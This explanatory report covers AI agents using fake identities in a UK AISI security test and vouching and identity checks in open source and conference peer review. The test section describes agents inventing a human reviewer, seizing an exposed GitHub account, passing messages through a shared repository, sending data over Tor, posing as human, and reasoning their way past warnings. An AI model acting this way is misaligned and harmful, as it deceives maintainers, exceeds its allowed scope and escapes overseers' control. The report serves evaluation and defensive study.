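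Unlike the main run, in which one agent posed as several people, other runs had several agents sharing one account. One Mythos 5 agent had left the access credential for its GitHub account on a public page. Agents in separate runs, which had no private channel to each other, found the credential and took control of the account. They also used a shared repository as a message board, leaving instructions for the next agent. AISI reports that one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge.

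So accounts did not reliably correspond to operators. One agent could control two accounts, and different agents could comment from the same account. This weakens any check that relies on an account's past, because the agent that controls the account today may not be the one that earned its good record. Douceur's model ruled out stolen identities, but here the agent had left the credential in the open, so others could use the account without stealing it.

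It is debatable whether these agents were separate enough for their endorsements to count as independent. They made their own decisions, but nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions used the same model, and all the agents were working on the same exercise. Even if each had opened its own account and reviewed code honestly, they would probably have made many of the same mistakes, as AI judges do.

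GitHub later suspended the shared account. Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human.

### Faults in the test

AISI accepts some of the blame. The prompt for the two most serious Mythos 5 runs mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network, so it seemed to the agent from its instructions that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods. But the mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some other runs with correct instructions.

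AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. It also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters had attacked real targets. That is a reasonable view of the hacking, but the set-up does less to explain why an agent invented a reviewer. Internet access made the deception possible, but nobody had suggested it. According to The Record, AISI said the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks did not involve deceiving people, although those agents had broken into real systems.

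### Did the agent take the maintainer for a real person?

The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August AISI said its evidence on what the agent understood was mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments AISI's researchers then ran to find out more.

When an agent works for many hours, it periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached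 the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answers. But even with the full set of 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 trials.

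The researchers also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated and judged many of them invalid. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such files. It also cited the small number of downloads and changes that the maintainer had approved within a minute. Other arguments were circular, for example that the exercise must have a solution and so the maintainer must be part of it. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

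The maintainer in these experiments really was simulated, and a model that recognised this might attack more readily than it would in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues think the problem is small for Mythos 5, which stated in fewer than 10% of a related set of simulations that its tools' results were fabricated. The experiments also depend heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

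The agent decided that a real person was fake because their public traces looked too neat or too automated. A maintainer checking whether a suspicious account is a sock puppet could make the same mistake, because they have much the same kind of evidence. The mistake will become easier to make as more developers work through AI tools and real people's accounts look more automated.

The reviewer account's approval was worthless to the maintainer whatever the agent believed. The agent's beliefs matter more for predicting what agents will do in ordinary work. An agent that deceives only simulated people would be fairly harmless if it could tell them apart from real ones, but Mythos 5 could not do this reliably.

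### How common the behaviour is

One 34.5-hour run shows that an AI agent can invent a reviewer for its own code, but it gives little evidence of how often agents would do so. AISI stressed in August that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, most of them several times, to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 60% of its attempts at the scenarios. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four models.

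Delivering malicious code does not require a false endorsement, but the researchers also recorded when a model created a fake identity or influenced a human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 attempts and influenced a reviewer in 11. It ran out of room for its working history in most of those attempts, so longer tests might have produced higher numbers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities. But it stated in 89% of its attempts that its tools' results were fabricated, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

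Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, while the other five models mostly said they judged the attack harmful or against the rules. In one scenario, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan after failing to get an email address or a GitHub account. Ordinary sign-up checks can therefore still stop some attempts, though they did not stop the real one in July.

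Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be no safer on a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The newer models suspected that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its attempts.

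### Responses from the developers, GitHub and AISI

Anthropic's first statement focused on "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company was blunter about the model itself in its own assessment, published on 23 October, where it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI said it was also working with OpenAI on the investigation.

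GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI found no evidence of harm, although some of the agents' actions had limited effects on real systems. In one run, an agent's code ran inside at least 53 isolated containers belonging to an automated GitHub service, with no sign that it got out of them.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that most testing could resume, after it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests.

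AISI said in August that it also wanted an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the time of its October investigation, it was still sharing transcripts and access with METR for that review. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate incidents in the company's own tests, but it does not cover the AISI case.

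## Vouching and contributor records in open-source projects

The accounts that Mythos 5 opened during AISI's test were new enough to look suspicious, but Jia Tan's account had a two-year record of useful work. Maintainers rely on such records to decide whose changes to read first and, eventually, whom to trust with a release. AI agents can now build a record much faster than a person can, and some projects have responded with vouching.

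### Good records in bulk

In February 2026 the security company Socket reported that an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun had opened 103 pull requests to 95 projects in two weeks. Some of the projects accepted its code. Socket was more worried about the reputation the account was gaining from these contributions than about the code itself.

A record of merged changes is evidence of good intentions only if saboteurs seldom have one. Suppose 30% of honest newcomers go on to have ten changes accepted, but only 1% of saboteurs do, because the rest lack the patience. Honest newcomers are then 30 times as likely as saboteurs to reach ten. If saboteurs have AI agents do the work and 15% of them reach ten, honest newcomers are only twice as likely to get there, even though the changes are as good as before.

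An operator with many accounts can also choose which one to use. If each of a hundred accounts has a 5% chance of ending up with a spotless record, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. The maintainer sees only that account and has no way of knowing about the other 99.

People also inflate these records without doing the work. OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant, had badges showing how many of a contributor's pull requests the project had merged. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainer Vincent Koc recalls that people copied other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. Koc does not say how many used agents.

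### Fedora: an agent with somebody else's history

The account in Fedora's spring 2026 case had a real history that predated AI agents. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report from the Linux news site LWN, its owner had been filing and discussing bugs since at least 2016. On 7 April the account began changing bug priorities without explanation, assigning itself dozens of bugs, and closing others with comments that merely restated the problem.

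The agent also sent a change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. It described the change as a fix for failed installations, but the code dealt with an apparently unrelated setting. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with new justifications until the maintainer merged the change. The agent wore the maintainer down with a great deal of text from one account, whereas the XZ attacker had used extra accounts to do so. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but It's FOSS, another Linux news site, reports that two related changes had already been released in version 45.5.

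Adam Williamson, a Fedora developer, raised the alarm on 27 May. The account's owner told him privately that someone had stolen the login details and that the agent was not his. A later message in the owner's name pointed to a replacement GitHub account, which Williamson found was an hour old. He also found another account probably linked to the same agent. He saw nothing openly malicious in the agent's work, and nobody has established who ran it or why.

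Fedora removed the account from its groups. The possible theft also revived an argument about requiring a second login step, which Fedora's developers had discussed after the XZ attack but had not made compulsory. That might not have helped here, since much of the activity took place on a bug tracker and on GitHub, which have separate logins. Whether or not there was a theft, the owner's ten-year record on the account was no guide to what the agent would do.

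### GitHub's limits on contributions

Maintainers mostly complain about volume. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that monthly merged pull requests on the site rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by 2026. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, describes a Linux Foundation survey estimating that a quarter of incoming pull requests may be "AI slop" (low-quality machine output).

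GitHub has responded by giving projects more control over pull requests. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people they have added as members (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Since June, they have also been able to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Pull requests opened by a user's AI agent count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the AI project AutoGPT, told GitHub that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again.

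These controls reduce volume but don't identify who is behind an account. The cap applies to each user in each project, so an operator with ten accounts has ten times the allowance. Kai Gritun averaged just over one pull request per project and would rarely have reached any cap. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that on 28 October GitHub began letting projects automatically exempt accounts from contribution limits once they reach a certain age or have had enough pull requests merged in that project. A patient operator can meet either condition, but merged pull requests are the better test because a record earned in one project does not count in the next. A mistaken exemption does limited damage, since it only lets an account submit more changes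 for review.

### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a stricter system in February 2026. Writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, he argues that the effort of understanding a project and preparing a change used to filter out most poor contributions, and that AI tools have removed that filter.

A project using Vouch keeps a plain text file with one account name per line. A minus sign in front of a name means the project has denounced that account, and a reason can follow the name. When somebody opens a pull request, an automatic check looks for the author in the file. Bots and collaborators with write access pass without a vouch. If the author is denounced or unknown, the check can close the pull request before anyone reads it. A more lenient setting blocks only denounced accounts.

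To admit someone, a collaborator comments "vouch" and the software updates the file; "denounce" works the same way. Each project decides what a person must do to earn a vouch. "I'm not the value police for the world," Hashimoto wrote in the announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

With the standard GitHub set-up, a vouched newcomer can contribute but cannot vouch for anyone else, so one mistaken vouch lets in only one account. The chain that Douceur described, in which false identities admit more false identities, can start only if that account later becomes a collaborator, as Jia Tan did at XZ.

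Projects can also use each other's lists, so that someone trusted in one is automatically trusted in another. In *Show HN*, a developer using the name rosslazer describes a program that gathers every Vouch file it can find on GitHub and gives each user a score, with vouches from projects that have more stars counting for more. The developer planned to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. But stars are also endorsements, and one operator can give them from many accounts.

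On 16 February, eleven days after Hashimoto created Vouch, the software index ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars and 45 copies of the code, which shows interest more than use. Hashimoto called the system experimental and said Ghostty uses it, but there seem to be no published figures on how many other projects have adopted it, how much poor code it has stopped, or how many good contributors it has turned away.

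### Trust networks and attack edges

One predecessor of Vouch is the trust metric of Advogato, a community site founded in 1999 for free-software developers. Computer scientists later worked out how much protection a network of trust can give. Haifeng Yu, Michael Kaminsky and colleagues published a scheme called SybilGuard in 2006 and an improved one, SybilLimit, in 2008.

Trust between identities can be drawn as a map, with a dot for each identity and a line between any two that trust each other. Honest people make up one region. An attacker can invent any number of identities and join them to each other, creating a false region of any size. But the attacker can't create a line between the two regions, called an attack edge, unless an honest person agrees to it. If there are few attack edges, the false region has few connections to the honest one, however large it is.

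SybilGuard traces routes through the network to find those threads. Each participant randomly pairs incoming lines with outgoing ones and keeps the pairing, so routes that arrive on a given line always leave on the same outgoing line. A member compares its own routes with a newcomer's and accepts the newcomer if enough of them cross.

In a well-connected network of n honest people, two routes of about √n × log n steps will very probably cross, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in fairly small groups. A route from the false region must pass over an attack edge before it can cross an honest route inside the honest region. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter over the same attack edge follow the same path from there. Members limit how many identities they accept through any one crossing point, so each attack edge admits a limited number.

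That number grows roughly as √n × log n, and was about 2,000 false identities per attack edge in a simulated network of a million people. SybilLimit uses many short routes instead of a few long ones and compares only their final steps, which reduces the number to roughly log n, or about ten in the same simulation. No scheme of this kind can get far below one, because a fake identity with one deceived friend looks exactly like an honest newcomer with one real friend.

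A single project's Vouch list does well by that standard, since each mistaken vouch admits one account. But that is because a maintainer decides on every newcomer, whereas SybilGuard and SybilLimit were meant to let people accept strangers whom nobody they know has met.

Both schemes assume that attack edges are scarce and that honest people are connected well enough for a random walk to reach any part of their region quickly. In 2010, Bimal Viswanath and colleagues showed that such schemes work largely by identifying the tight community around the person doing the checking. They can therefore mistake honest people in a distant community for false identities. This might happen to a small group of developers in a country with few links to the main project.

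Attack edges may also be easy to get. In 2011, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues reported running 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. As many as 80% of people accepted a friend request when they already shared many friends with the account, so each acceptance made later ones more likely. The accounts were run by simple programs, long before AI agents. The rate would presumably be lower for vouching for a contributor, which is a more serious step than accepting a friend request.

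### What helpful agents would change

If an attacker on a network of a million developers won ten attack edges by hand, SybilLimit would admit about 100 false identities at the simulated rates, and SybilGuard about 20,000. If agents won 1,000 edges by doing useful work for many people, SybilLimit would admit about 10,000 and SybilGuard about two million, twice the number of honest developers. The limit per edge is the same in both cases, so the total grows with the number of edges.

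Shared Vouch lists create a different problem, because one project's mistake admits the same account to many others. Suppose 50 projects use Vouch, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a false account that sends it useful changes. If the projects keep separate lists, an account that sends changes to all 50 gets into one on average.

If 50 projects accept each other's vouches, one mistaken vouch gets a contributor into all of them. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of making that mistake. A person with time to approach only five projects has a 10% chance of getting a vouch from at least one. An agent that approaches all 50 has a 64% chance, which means it gets into 32 projects on average. If its work is good enough to raise each project's chance of a mistake to 5%, its chance of getting in everywhere rises to 92%. These figures assume that projects make their mistakes independently.

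The false contributor would then be on 50 lists because 49 projects had copied one project's vouch. The copies add no evidence, though they could look like 49 more endorsements. It would be better to import a vouch only when at least two projects had each made the decision for themselves. If each of the 50 projects has an independent 2% chance of being fooled, this rule reduces the false contributor's chance of getting in everywhere from 64% to 26%. The lists would have to show where each vouch came from. Vouch's file format has room for such a note but does not require one.

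### What signatures and identity checks prove

Maintainers who vouch for an account have a person in mind, so it matters whether that person is sending the code. The author's name on a commit is poor evidence of who sent it because, according to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), it is only text, and anyone with write access can enter any name and email address. An attacker who takes over a minor account could make a commit look like a trusted maintainer's. In October 2026 GitHub began recording which logged-in user sent each commit, and projects can now reject a commit if the committer's email address does not belong to that user.

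Developers can sign a commit with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the signer controls the key, but it doesn't show who the signer is. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored XZ archives, for example, were valid. One operator can also create a hundred keys or give one to an agent.

Key-signing is meant to connect keys to people. Two developers meet, check each other's identity documents, and sign each other's public keys, creating a network of people who have checked one another. Debian requires would-be developers to have a key that existing members have signed. Linux kernel developers built a similar network after intruders broke into their servers in 2011.

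Meeting in person makes false identities much harder to use, but only if people check identity documents carefully. At Debian's 2006 conference, many people accepted an identity card from the developer Martin Krafft that no government had issued. Even a perfect check establishes only a person's legal name. It would not have shown what Jia Tan intended, and ten employees of one organisation could all pass it honestly while acting on the same orders.

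In early 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, and colleagues presented a possible replacement called Linux ID. It would let a developer collect digital credentials from different issuers. An employer could confirm that the developer works there, and another developer could confirm knowing them. Some credentials could attest that the holder is a real person, which World ID tries to establish with iris scans. Credentials about relationships would record the links between people that SybilGuard relies on, but a developer could still be deceived into issuing one to a fake identity, which would create an attack edge.

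| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's record of who sent a commit | Somebody logged in to this account sent it | Who was using the account |
| Signed commit | The signer controlled a particular key | Who that is, and how many other keys they have |
| Key signed after an identity check | Another developer accepted a document with this legal name | Whether the document was real, and whom the person works for |
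| Relationship credential | Another developer stated that they know the holder | Whether that developer is honest and was not deceived |
| Entry in a Vouch file | A collaborator allowed this account to contribute, or copied someone who did | Who runs the account now |

*The Contributor Pledge* (Nesbitt, 2026) announced a public list of people who have promised to respect maintainers' time, for instance by sending only changes they have tested. Maintainers can check whether a contributor has signed, and can point to the signature if that person breaks the rules. But a signature is little evidence of good faith, because signing takes almost no effort.

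### Does vouching shut out newcomers?

Newcomers have the most to lose from vouching, because they have no record and know nobody. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. OpenClaw's experience suggests that such people are worth having. Koc says a good proportion of the first-time pull requests it merged came from non-developers who had used an agent to solve a problem of their own.

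Projects also find their next maintainers among newcomers. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), which announced tighter rules for contributing to a popular game engine, explains that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it teaches a possible future maintainer. Reviewers lose that reward when their advice goes to a machine.

Supporters of vouching can argue that newcomers get no attention under an open policy either if machine-written submissions exhaust the reviewers. Vouching is also milder than some alternatives. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects that refuse all outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. A newcomer to a project that uses Vouch may only need to introduce themselves and discuss an idea before sending code.

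This reply works less well against capable agents. If the test is a thoughtful introduction, a language model can write one in seconds, while a shy person or someone writing in a second language may give up. Hashimoto built Vouch to stop careless people who send machine output without reading it, and such a test will stop them, but it will not do much against a patient operator.

Shared lists also make mistaken exclusions worse. If each of 50 projects has a 1% chance of wrongly denouncing a given newcomer, and all of them honour each other's denunciations, the newcomer has about a 40% chance of being barred from all of them. Projects could reduce this risk by importing vouches but not denunciations, or by offering an appeal.

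### Should a patch be judged only on its content?

Many programmers think a patch's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, says that "nobody cares if you wrote the code or not" as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. OpenClaw's maintainers ask for test results, screenshots, and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent. These are a form of contributor provenance, which is checkable information about who made a contribution, with what tools and history. Transcripts and screenshots can be faked, so a test that the maintainer can run is the most useful item.

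One weakness of the principle is that judging content takes time. As GitHub puts it, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Automated tests help. Chiang reports that at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, nobody spends time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 automatic checks.

Reviewers also miss things, as Collin missed the typo that disabled a security feature in XZ. If one in a hundred changes from strangers is sabotage, and one in a thousand from people with reliable vouches, a stranger's change starts out ten times as likely to be sabotage. It is still about ten times as likely after equally careful reviews have approved both. So even someone who cares only about the code has reason to consider who sent it.

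Vouching becomes dangerous if it leads a maintainer to read a trusted person's code less carefully. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders address the volume of contributions but not trust, because most attacks come through accounts that projects already trust. The XZ attack and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, both came through such accounts. Two cases do not show that most attacks do, and the AISI agent used brand-new accounts. But they are a good reason for projects to use a vouch only to decide whose work to read, and to check code and restrict who can publish releases as strictly for vouched contributors as for anyone else.

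## False reviewer identities at AI conferences

Scientific conferences judge a would-be reviewer by what the named person has published, whereas software projects mostly judge an account by what it has done. This gives people a reason to impersonate real scientists. In 2024 and 2025, staff at a reviewing platform found dozens of accounts whose operators had done so in order to review their own papers.

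### How conferences recruit and assign reviewers

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the big AI conferences accept roughly 15% to 25% of the papers they receive. One of them, AAAI, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). ICML, another large conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026 (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

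Conference organisers cannot personally know all the reviewers they need, so they often recruit through open calls. A volunteer fills in an online form with a job title, an institution, links to past papers and an email address. The organisers check that the papers show enough expertise, then email the address on the form. They have confirmed that the named scientist is qualified, but not that this scientist filled in the form.

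Software matches reviewers to papers. It gives each possible pair a similarity score, which is higher if the paper resembles the reviewer's past work and if the reviewer has "bid" for it, meaning asked to review it. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total score, typically with three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer. It also rules out conflicts of interest, such as reviewing one's own paper, but only those that appear in its data, so it could assign a paper to its own author under a second name.

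Editors treat three favourable reports as three separate judgements because the authors did not choose the reviewers and have no known ties to them. Suppose each honest reviewer backs a bad paper 20% of the time, like the code reviewers in the earlier example. A bad paper will then get at least two favourable reports out of three about 10% of the time if all three reviewers are honest, 36% if an author controls one of them, and 100% if an author controls two. At real conferences, a senior "meta-reviewer" reads the reports and recommends a decision instead of simply counting votes, and may discount an enthusiastic report with little in it.

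### What OpenReview found

OpenReview, a non-profit platform, runs peer review for most leading AI conferences. Its staff investigated suspicious profiles between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports 94 false profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers.

Impostors signed up as reviewers with another researcher's name, employer and publications, but gave an email address they controlled. Once the organisers had accepted them, they tried to get assigned the papers they had submitted under their real names. They sometimes succeeded by bidding for those papers, or by adjusting the false profile or the paper's wording to make the two look like a good match. They then gave those papers favourable reviews. Some impostors made several profiles to improve their chances, and others traded favourable reviews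 with another dishonest researcher.

Each of the 94 profiles had an email address that somebody had confirmed by clicking on a link sent by OpenReview. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputed universities, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses for the same inbox. Often, the impostor or an accomplice had created an alias resembling the name of somebody else at the university. The address would therefore have passed a check that compared it with the claimed employer.

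People outside a university may also be able to get such addresses. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article about the investigation recalled a 2022 report by Nick Wise that some universities sell blocks of addresses to outsiders.

Staff found 94 false profiles, but Shah and colleagues do not say how many profiles the staff examined, how many false ones they may have missed, or how many people were behind the 94. The count therefore does not give a rate. Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they could do real damage, and guessed from experience that about one reviewer profile in 200 might be false. At a conference the size of ICML, that would be 85 profiles. Even if the guess is right, the average is misleading because impostors try to get assigned their own papers, so a few papers would face a large risk and most would face almost none.

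Shah and colleagues blame dishonest researchers and do not attribute the fraud to AI. A person with a university account and some patience could have done all of it. An AI agent could plausibly write reviews in several distinct voices and keep several profiles active, but it would still need the university addresses. (Genuine reviewers who let a model write their reports are a separate problem, since the accounts there belong to the right people.)

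### Assigning reviewers partly by lottery

The usual method of matching reviewers to papers is easy to exploit because it is predictable. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. A reviewer whose past work made them only the eighth-best match for the paper never got it without bidding, but was certain to get it with these bids.

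Their remedy puts a cap, q, on the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. The software first chooses a probability for every pair to maximize the expected total similarity without exceeding q. It then draws the assignment by a lottery that preserves those probabilities. For example, suppose two reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting each of two papers. One coin toss can decide whether the first reviewer gets the first paper and the second reviewer the second, or the other way round. Each pair then has the right probability, and each paper gets a reviewer. The full algorithm makes many such swaps, around longer loops of reviewers and papers, until every assignment is settled.

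The cap on a reviewer's chance of being assigned a particular paper holds however cleverly they bid. On data reconstructed from a 2018 conference, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity between reviewers and papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, first used a randomised method in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who helped to run it, report that the organisers wanted to stay close to the best match and that the highest probability for any reviewer and paper was 90%. The assignment kept 98% of the usual quality, but a single well-placed impostor could still have had a 90% chance of getting the paper they wanted.

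Several false profiles weaken the protection further, because the cap applies to each profile and not to the person behind it. The expected number of false reviewers on a paper is the sum of each false profile's probability of being assigned to it. With k false profiles, this can reach kq, up to the number of review places.

| False profiles (k) | Most false reviewers expected among three, q = 50% | Most expected, q = 90% |
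|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

Six well-placed profiles could take all three reviewer places on the paper even with a cap of 50%, because they can average three places out of three only by taking all three every time. For this worst case, all six must look like better matches than nearly all the genuine experts, which means impersonating six researchers with suitable careers. Tuning the profiles would help, since Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that a cooperating author and reviewer can also game the automated comparison of texts. OpenReview has since offered organisers safeguards against this.

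Organisers could lower the cap, but they would soon run out of reviewers. A 10% cap would hold five false profiles to the same expected number of assignments to a paper as a 50% cap allows one profile, but every paper would then need at least 30 possible reviewers. Jecmen and colleagues found that no valid assignment existed at a 10% cap for one small conference, which had only 24 reviewers.

Jecmen and colleagues also show how to allow at most one reviewer from each known group, such as a university, on any paper, which is a better defense against multiple profiles. They suggest this even for honest colleagues, whose opinions may not be "sufficiently independent". In a test with made-up groups of 15 reviewers, the rule did not lower match quality any further than the 50% cap already had. It would work well against an impostor whose aliases were all at one university, but it would not stop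 one with accomplices at three universities.

*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of assigning reviewers that discourages several suspicious patterns at once. In a test on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, it reduced the pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper from 163 under the ordinary method to 21. Pairs of people who bid on each other's papers and were assigned to review them fell from 86 to one. Match quality fell by 2.6%. But these rules depend on ties between the people named in the profiles. An impostor who reviews his or her own paper under another person's name can evade them, because the false profile has that person's co-authors and the impostor doesn't need to trade favourable reviews with anyone.

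It is not clear how much such fraud raises a paper's chance of acceptance. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated genuine reviewers who trade favours and found that two partners raised the chance of acceptance for each other's papers from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points with four partners, because larger groups compete for the same three reviewer places on each paper. One person with four false profiles might gain more, since all four could serve the same author.

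### Looking for cheats in the bids

Organisers would rather catch cheats than just limit what they can do. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted rings of colluding reviewers in two bidding datasets and tested several fraud-detection programs on them. When ten colluders bid for all of each other's papers, the best program's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Honest specialists in a small field also bid for each other's papers, so they look much like colluders. *CABAL* (2026), which used AI agents to simulate the reviewers, found that stricter filters identified colluders more precisely but missed most of them.

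The 2024 study assumed that false accounts were hard to create on reviewing platforms, so colluders would often use their real names. That same year, OpenReview's staff were finding the opposite. False names make the pattern even harder to see, because an impostor can bid from an account with no papers at the conference.

### Checking identities

Shah and colleagues recommend first checking that a would-be reviewer wrote the papers listed on the form. A platform can require the reviewer to use the same account or email address that submitted those papers. An impostor using a well-known scientist's name would fail without access to that scientist's account or email. This seems the best of the proposals for established researchers, because it checks the publication record that makes the name valuable. It can't verify newcomers to the platform, and it can wrongly reject people who have changed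 jobs and lost their old addresses.

ORCID, a free service that gives researchers a lasting identification number, could extend the check across publishers. ORCID does not verify identities or prevent duplicate registrations, so a login alone is weak evidence of someone's identity. The login becomes useful if the papers carry the number, because an impostor could open a new ORCID record but could not log in to the one attached to the papers. For this to work, computer science publishers would have to record the numbers much more consistently. Universities and other organisations can also add "trust markers" to a record, for example to confirm that the person works there.

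For reviewers with no papers on the platform, Shah and colleagues suggest vouching, as some software projects now require, but with consequences that extend to the person who vouches. An accomplice could still vouch for a false profile but would risk their own career, which is a stronger deterrent than losing an account that took an afternoon to create.

Removing duplicates works when one person has two profiles under slightly different names, or when an impostor copies someone who already has a profile. It fails if one impostor borrows the names of three scientists who have never signed up, because those profiles duplicate nothing. Shared internet addresses or browser settings might connect them, though honest colleagues in one laboratory may also share an internet address. Shah and colleagues also want universities to watch for aliases that resemble another person's name. This would address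 the problem at its source, but it depends on thousands of separate institutions.

Journal publishers have a broader plan, the Researcher Identity Verification Framework, which their trade association, STM, released in draft in March 2025. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* explains that an editor would first judge how risky a false identity would be, then ask for suitable evidence, such as an institutional login or ORCID trust markers. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) lists a passport or driving licence among the options. Of these measures, only a sound document check could show that two profiles with different names belong to one person, and only if the publisher compares the documents across profiles.

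Lloyd (2026), a member of the STM group, argues for small steps in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*. He thinks most identity fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research in bulk, so even a slight extra cost per identity could make them unprofitable. He notes that anyone can open a Gmail account for almost nothing and have a bot answer its messages. His argument applies much less well to the impostors at OpenReview, who needed only a few identities each and stood to gain a publication. Two of his first suggestions, confirming email addresses and encouraging institutional ones, would have stopped hardly any of them.

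### Adoption by late 2026

Conferences have changed how they assign papers more than how they vet reviewers. NeurIPS used randomised assignment again in 2025. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which serves language research, no longer let reviewers bid on papers. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) concludes that no single measure has proved sufficient.

OpenReview had already put several of its own recommendations into practice by the time of the 2025 report, but they are not listed in it. According to its current guide, *Signing up for OpenReview*, the site restricts duplicate information, so two profiles cannot list the same personal homepage. People who sign up with a recognised institutional address can activate their profiles immediately, while those with a public address such as Gmail may wait up to two weeks for a moderator. Of the 94 false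 profiles, 92 had the kind of address that allows immediate activation. OpenReview may also make checks that it does not advertise.

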